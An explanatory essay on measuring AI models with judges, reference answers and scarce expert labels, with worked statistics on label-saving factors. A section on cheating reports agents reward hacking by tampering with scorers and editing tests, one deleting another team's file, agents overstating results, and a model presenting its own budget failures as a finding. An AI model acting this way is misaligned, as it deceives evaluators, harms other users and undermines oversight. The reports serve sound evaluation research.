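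When a checker errs in only one direction, an evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. Suppose a test suite never fails a correct program and passes 700 of every 1,000 programs, and 5% of the passed programs are wrong. The true score is then 66.5%. With unlimited test runs and random labels, the factor is 6.7. But every failed program is known to be wrong, so labeling it adds no information. Using all 300 labels on passed programs raises the factor to 9.6. The standard error is then 0.9 points, compared with 2.7 for 300 random labels without the tests. The evaluator needs good reason to believe that the tests never fail a correct program, because labels on passed programs cannot reveal such errors.

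Simulators replace an expensive physical trial, such as a robot picking up a cup, with a calculation. A calculation that is correct for the simulated world can still be wrong about the real one, for example because the simulator models friction badly. A system trained in the simulator may learn to exploit the mistake, so the simulator's specificity can be worse for the systems that score best. Real trials serve as ground-truth labels, and an evaluator could combine 10,000 simulated attempts with 100 real ones, as with a judge's verdicts and expert labels.

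### Reference answers

A judge with a reference answer can check a new answer by comparing the two. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model too weak to solve a problem from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, can still reliably check an answer to it when given the solution, because it doesn't have to search for one. The paper also uses spot checks and agreement between several judges, so it doesn't rely on any single judge.

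A judge can still make mistakes when comparing an answer with a reference. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, the judge that ranked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the wrong order had the reference answers. Most of its errors came from failing to recognise that two expressions were equal.

A reference answer is itself ground truth that somebody has to produce. But the same answer can be used to grade every model, whereas an expert has to judge each model's essay separately. Suppose an expert takes an hour to write each reference answer, at the $86 used earlier. The table compares 1,000 reference answers with 300 new labels for each model, assuming that software can check models' answers against the reference answers without error.

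| Models evaluated | Cost per model with 1,000 reference answers | Cost per model with 300 new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $86,000 | $25,800 |
| 4 | $21,500 | $25,800 |
| 10 | $8,600 | $25,800 |
| 50 | $1,720 | $25,800 |

Writing the reference answers takes less total work than collecting new labels for each model once evaluators test at least four models. The reference answers also give more precise results, since scoring a 90% model on 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 0.95 points, compared with 1.73 for 300 labels. If a reference answer took three hours to write, the two methods would take the same amount of work at ten models. Evaluators can run large multiple-choice and mathematics benchmarks on every new model because they already have the labels, even though no judge has beaten the statistical limit.

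Reusing reference answers has risks. A wrong reference answer penalises every model that gets the question right. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and a model that repeats the errors in the answer key can score higher. The answers may also leak into training data, so that later models score well without being able to solve the problems. An evaluator who replaces a fifth of the questions each year also has to pay for new reference answers.

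If an AI judge makes the comparison, its errors still need correcting for each model. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.97, about 80 expert labels would measure the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time as precisely as 300 labels would without the judge. Each label should also take less work than usual, because the expert already has the reference answer.

### Judges with tools and judges trained for one task

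Some judges can look for evidence that is missing from the answer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations where this matters. In the first, the evidence is in the environment where the work was done. For example, an AI agent reports that it has updated a database, and only the database shows whether it did. In the second, the judge lacks a fact, such as whether a drug dose matches current prescribing information. A judge that only reads the text has to guess, and will tend to pass confident reports of work that never happened. Opening the file, running the code or looking up the guideline can raise the judge's specificity in such cases.

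You et al. compared five tool-using judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains on tests of preference. That is plausible, because a judge can't look up which of two letters reads better. These judges can also search for the wrong thing, rely on a bad source or stop too early, and each extra check adds to the cost of a verdict.

Training a judge for one task can also reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues mention this option for tasks with abundant training data. A specialised judge can make few mistakes on its own task even if it is weak at everything else. The training labels, like reference answers, have to be collected in advance, and they may come from earlier models. But in an experiment by Singh, Xu and colleagues, small trained judges lost up to 6.2 points of accuracy on newer models' answers, so evaluators cannot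 assume that the savings will last.

### Cheating as checker error

A test suite that works well on honest attempts may work badly on an agent that tries to pass it by any means. Developers use the term reward hacking when an agent gets a high score without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) introduces tasks that offer such shortcuts, including skipping verification steps, inferring the answer from nearby metadata and tampering with the functions that calculate the score.

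Successful cheating lowers the checker's specificity, because the checker passes wrong work. In one example, a model solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, and the checker's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.97.

| | Honest model | Model that fools the checker on 40 more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions passed | 582 | 582 |
| Wrong solutions passed | 12 | 52 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Raw score | 59.4% | 63.4% |
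| Label-saving factor | 8.3 | 3.7 |

Cheating on 4% of the tasks more than halves the factor.

Real agents vary widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a test that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. It counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

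| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the tracker cannot reliably rank the best models. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

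These rates do not directly measure the share of false passes on an ordinary benchmark, because the scenarios are Gray Swan's own and some of the behaviour, such as deleting the other team's file, harms someone without necessarily fooling a scorer. But differences this large suggest that the same tests could have quite different specificities for different models. Suppose one agent solves 60% of its tasks and fools the checker on another 20%, while an honest agent solves 75%. Their raw scores are 79.4% and 73.5%, so the weaker agent ranks higher.

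Other evaluators have found cheating without trying to tempt models into it. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, every frontier model did this in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Failed attempts don't lower specificity, so successful ones matter more here. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If a scorer passed all of these runs and half of all runs passed, at most 42% of all runs would have passed honestly.

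A checker can correctly accept an answer that isn't evidence of the ability being tested. NIST read the transcripts of agents attempting 40 Cybench tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system and find a secret string. It found three cases in which GPT-5 passed by finding the string or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents have to fix old bugs in public software, has a similar weakness, since later versions of the software contain the fixes.

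An AI judge may be a better defence against cheating than more tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding tests hidden from the agent improved detection only minimally. AISI also used an AI monitor to read each run's reasoning and actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but the monitor may still miss cases, so AISI treats its reported rates of cheating as lower bounds.

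The corrections from earlier sections still work when agents cheat, provided that the expert labels are correct. But cheating that fools the checker may also fool an expert who sees only the finished program and its passing tests. The expert needs the full record of what the agent did and a rule, set in advance, for labeling runs that reach a correct result by a forbidden method.

### How much work automatic checks can cover

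With enough effort, evaluators can arguably make most valuable work checkable. Mathematicians can state problems in Lean, engineers can write more thorough tests, and professionals can break a vague assignment into specific requirements. The MKA benchmark broke its tasks into an average of about 71 criteria each, and its judge reached 96.2% agreement with experts. Writing the criteria takes a lot of work, but evaluators can reuse them for every model they test, as they can with reference answers.

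The opposing view is that the parts of a job that make it valuable often don't fit into a checklist. You et al. note that automatic metrics need a target that people can state formally, and work poorly for open-ended writing, fine differences in quality and judgments that depend on context. The MKA figure doesn't settle this, because it measures agreement on individual criteria. A financial plan could satisfy all 71 criteria and still be bad advice. METR's report also describes agents doing easier versions of tasks and overstating what they had achieved, which a checklist might not catch.

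Both views may be right for different tasks, and an evaluator can test which one applies. Suppose experts would accept 60% of a model's reports, and the checklist passes 97% of the acceptable ones. If experts label a random sample of reports and the checklist can be run on an unlimited number, the factor by which it reduces the expert labels needed depends on how many of the unacceptable reports it catches.

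| Unacceptable reports caught | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|
| 97% | 8.3 |
| 75% | 2.3 |
| 69% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 |

This checklist therefore has to catch about seven in ten unacceptable reports to save half the labels. Testing this would require experts to judge a random sample of whole reports without seeing the checklist's results. For many kinds of open-ended work, the checklist may well catch fewer than that, but it could still be worth using, since even reducing the number of labels by a factor of 1.5 saves a third of them.

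## Evaluating frontier models when ground truth is scarce or disputed

Evaluators still depend on experts to grade open-ended work that cannot be graded with tests or checklists. Experts are expensive and often disagree, and on the hardest tasks there may be nobody who can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

### Planning a label budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to separate a 90% model from a 92% model, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap then has to be 2.80 standard errors wide. Of these, 1.96 are needed for the 95% interval to exclude zero, and the other 0.84 allow for bad luck, since an estimate falls further than that below its true value only 20% of the time. If experts label different questions for each model,

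labels per model = 2.80² × [b₁(1 − b₁) + b₂(1 − b₂)]/gap² = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0736)/0.02² = 3,210

If a judge is no better than the models, its factor is at most 2b, which leaves a variance of (1 − b)/2 per label, or 0.05 and 0.04 here. The costs in the table assume one hour per label at Mercor's advertised average of $86 an hour, and unlimited free verdicts from the judge.

| Plan | Labels per model | Cost for both models |
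|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3,210 | $552,000 |
| The running example's judge | 2,346 | $404,000 |
| Best possible judge no better than the models | 1,766 | $304,000 |

Having experts label both models' answers to the same questions could save more than any of these judges. If the models' results differ on 6% of questions, about 1,170 labels per model are enough without a judge, at a cost of $201,000.

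The evaluator can also collect more human labels on the parts of a benchmark where the judge is weak. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with two halves of 500 answers, where the judge's squared correlation with human ratings is 0.8 on one half and 0.3 on the other. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 94 ratings, 33 on the first half and 61 on the second. A plan that divides the ratings badly needs 195 for the same precision. But the gain over labelling the same share of each part is modest, at most 12.9% in the paper's examples and barely 2% when the squared correlations are 0.6 and 0.3.

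### Evaluations that rely on people

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. In a pilot experiment, one of those two, GPT-6 Astra, set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing, and a grader who read only the write-up might well have believed it.

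In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and again none met the employee standard. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a bad sign for using them to judge such tasks.

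The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. Human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these evaluators with an AI agent that opens both sets of files and inspects them as a client would. The researchers adjusted the agent's passing threshold until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then ran it on two newer models.

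| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Here too, calibration on old models fails on new ones. Checking the work properly requires skill with professional software, which the judge lacks for the same reasons as the agents it grades. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture made by an image generator, a mismatch that only someone who opened the 3D file would notice.

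Correcting this judge with new labels would save few labels. Even if it accepted every project that people accepted, more than half of its acceptances would be wrong. The two pass rates then limit the label-saving factor to 1.4 for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 for Opus 4.8. Those error rates may already be out of date, since Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when announcing it in November 2026.

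For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 business problems from their own experience and graded six models' answers. An expert took about five hours to grade all six answers to one problem, and two experts graded each answer, so grading took more than 4,000 hours in total. At $86 an hour that would cost about $355,000, though the company behind the evaluation paid fixed stipends based on early-career salaries. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the problems. On a subset of 33 problems, experts' answers scored 92.4% in blind grading.

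Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade every answer. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, but exaggerated the differences between them.

| Model | Quality score (1–5), experts | Quality score, AI judge | Checklist items met, experts | Checklist items met, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
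| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The quality scores support Arnal and colleagues' conclusion that the judge overrates the best models and underrates the worst. On the checklists, however, the judge scored all six models lower than the experts did, and the gap was largest for the weakest.

AI judges do worst at assessing research ideas. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The test uses 92 pairs of these proposals in which one was clearly preferred. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models scored within the range of chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

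Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate how often researchers prefer one model's proposals to another's, and the two models are evenly matched. If the judge agrees with researchers 60% of the time and errs equally often in both directions, the squared correlation between their preferences is (2 × 0.60 − 1)², or 0.04. The judge would then reduce the number of researcher labels needed by 4%, from 300 to 288. The 60% figure comes from only 92 pairs, but even at 70%, the top of its 95% interval, the reduction would be 16%.

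These evaluations all have far fewer than 3,210 items. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, and people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's and 20 of Opus 4.8's, a difference that could easily be chance. An AI judge can't help there, because its verdicts add information only about answers that people haven't labelled. People already grade every project, so more precision would require more projects.

Small evaluations can still separate models whose performance is further apart. In EuroExec, where every model answered the same questions and received graded scores, about 100 questions were typically enough to distinguish each model from the next in the ranking. Evaluating later models the same way is harder, because Arnal and colleagues expect to lose access to their experts over time and a new panel would produce different scores.

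### When the experts are wrong or disagree

All the corrections described so far treat the label as the truth. If the label is an expert's opinion, the evaluation estimates how often experts approve of the model's answers. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time, but experts accept three in ten of its wrong answers because they are well written. The accuracy estimate will then centre on 93%, and buying more labels will only narrow the interval around that figure. A judge that accepts the same wrong answers will correlate better with the labels and appear more useful.

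Random mistakes are less misleading, but they increase the number of labels needed. If experts mislabel 5% of answers at random, the 90% and 92% models appear to score 86.0% and 87.8%. The gap is smaller and each label is noisier, so separating the models takes 5,510 labels per model instead of 3,210. The judge also looks worse because it cannot predict the experts' mistakes. In the running example, its factor with unlimited verdicts falls from 1.40 to 1.21.

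Disagreement between experts limits even a perfect judge, as it did with crowdworkers' ratings. If two experts' scores for the same answer have correlation R, and their individual deviations are independent, the factor is at most 1/(1 − R). In EuroExec, R was 0.29 for the quality scores and 0.52 for the checklists, so the maximum factors are 1.4 and 2.1. These correlations pool answers from all six models, so the limits for a single model are probably lower.

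The same reasoning helps explain why DeepSeek's rankings matched those of individual experts better than the experts' rankings matched each other's (a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.51, against 0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's more widely spread scores. We would also expect this result if the judge roughly follows average opinion while each expert adds personal variation. Either way, the result doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert at recognising good advice.

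Discussion can reduce noise, though the evidence is thin. In TASTE, researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the resulting preferences with those of researchers outside the discussion. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It rose to 68% only among post-discussion judgments that the rater described as strongly confident. There were just 65 such comparisons between proposals for the same prompt. Requiring a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale raised agreement further. The final test therefore covers clear cases and provides little evidence about the close calls that made up most of the original data. The raters initially had about six minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about TASTE doubted that they or the models had enough resources to form a considered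 opinion.

### Errors in answer keys

Benchmarks with fixed answer keys avoid disagreement between graders, but the keys contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that 6.5% of MMLU questions have an error, such as a wrong key or ambiguous wording. Harder benchmarks are more difficult to check. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

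Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI now audits benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that in one batch of eight benchmarks, the reviewers verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four. Benchmarks can have flaws other than wrong answer keys, but the result gives little reason to assume that the keys are correct.

If 6.5% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered 95% of questions correctly would score about 89%, and more than half of its answers marked wrong would be correct. Evaluators often find such errors by re-examining the questions that strong models fail. This can only raise those models' scores, because it never finds wrong answers that were marked correct because of a faulty key. Rechecking a random sample of passes as well avoids this bias.

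### One label each or several

To find the better of two binary classifiers with a fixed number of noisy labels, it is usually better to collect one label for each of many items than to have three people label each of fewer items and take the majority. Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proved this in *Don't Label Twice* (2024).

For example, suppose each label is wrong 20% of the time, and the 90% and 92% models give different answers on 6% of questions. Each label is the answer to a question, so the same label scores both models. Mislabelling shrinks the apparent gap from 2 points to 1.2 with single labels and to 1.6 with majority votes of three. Majority votes are more accurate, so they require fewer questions, but each question needs three labels.

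| Method | Questions needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One label per question | 3,260 | 3,260 |
| Majority of three | 1,870 | 5,610 |

The result holds only if labels are right more than half the time, their errors are independent and favour neither model, and new questions are cheap. In this example, three labels per question become the better choice once adding a question costs more than about 1.7 labels. Questions may well cost more than that in EuroExec, where authors needed about 30 attempts to get a question and its checklist past an automatic difficulty test, and in the Remote Labor Index, where each project needs a professional's finished work and an agent may run for up to 24 hours.

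A single label per item is also unsuitable for reporting a score. If the labels are wrong 20% of the time, a model that is 90% accurate appears to score 74%. Correcting the score requires knowing the labels' error rate, which repeated labels on some items help to estimate.

### When no expert can label the answers

As models improve, more of their work may be beyond what experts can reliably assess. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". Statistically, an expert who makes as many mistakes as the model is just another judge, rather than a source of ground truth. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and the expert checking it is right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors. The expert will fail about 6% of the answers, giving the model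 a score of about 94%, but more than four in five of the failed answers will be correct.

Verdicts alone give one equation for three unknowns, so information about the truth has to come from another source. Formal proofs and executable tests are the best source where a task allows them, but most advice, research planning and design tasks do not.

Some answers can eventually be checked against outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a proposed experiment works. Evaluators can use these outcomes even if nobody can follow the model's reasoning, but the outcomes arrive late. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, so by the time a two-year outcome is known, nobody may be using the model any more. Outcomes are also noisy, since a good plan can fail through bad luck. And people usually carry out only the proposals they find promising, so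 the labelled answers are not a random sample. An evaluator could fix this by carrying out a random selection of proposals, if that is affordable and safe.

Consistency tests need no labels and give results immediately. If a model puts the chance of a drug's approval at 70% and the chance of its rejection at 50%, at least one figure is wrong, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI judges. They had each judge compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They then counted how often swapping the order changed the preference, and how many preferences would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

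When two verdicts on the same pair conflict, at least one is wrong, so a judge that contradicts itself on 25% of pairs must be wrong in at least 12.5% of its verdicts. A perfectly consistent judge can still have a high error rate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer would never contradict itself, but its verdicts might be unrelated to quality.

Feng, Wang and colleagues found that more consistent judges tended to be more accurate on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9 across 13 models. Consistency is therefore a reasonable way to screen out bad judges. But the correlation comes from questions that people could label, and it may not hold for questions they can't. People also did poorly on the same consistency test, with inconsistent preferences for about a third of pairs on complex tasks, which is a reason to doubt single human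 labels too.

The remaining option is to help the experts. An AI assistant might point to the doubtful step in a long proof, or find the file that contradicts an agent's report, so the expert only has to check that point. But the expert may miss whatever the assistant misses. If the assistant and the judge come from the same developer, they may overlook the same mistakes, and the expert's labels will then confirm the judge's errors instead of correcting them.

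Evaluators can measure assisted experts' sensitivity and specificity on problems that are too hard for the experts alone but have known answers, such as programs with planted bugs. Applying those rates to unsolved problems relies on the same assumption as shared calibration, and that assumption has failed even between models of similar ability. Of these options, assisted experts probably cover the widest range of work, but they depend most on assumptions that are hard to check.

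### When a rough estimate is enough

Many choices between models don't depend on a difference of two percentage points, so they may not need this much precision. Distinguishing a model that scores 80% from one that scores 90% takes about 196 labels per model, or $34,000 for both, without any AI judge. If a company would automate a task only when experts accept 95% of the results, expert labels on 20 randomly chosen results are enough to rule out a model whose work they accept 65% of the time. Such a model would get 19 or more acceptances out of 20 about once in 500 attempts.

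Uncorrected judges can also be good enough for some purposes. The judge for the Remote Labor Index ranked models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and placed the two newest models well above the rest. The Center for AI Safety considers it useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work the models can do. That seems right, at least while the differences between models are large. Such a judge may be enough for a developer checking whether a new version has improved. But a client who relied on its score of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 would expect nearly three times as many usable projects as the model delivers.

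A small random sample of ground-truth labels is safer than uncorrected judge verdicts, because the sample's wide confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, and uncorrected verdicts come with no such indication. An evaluator who can afford only 50 labels can report the estimate from those labels with its interval and use the judge to choose which answers to examine more closely.
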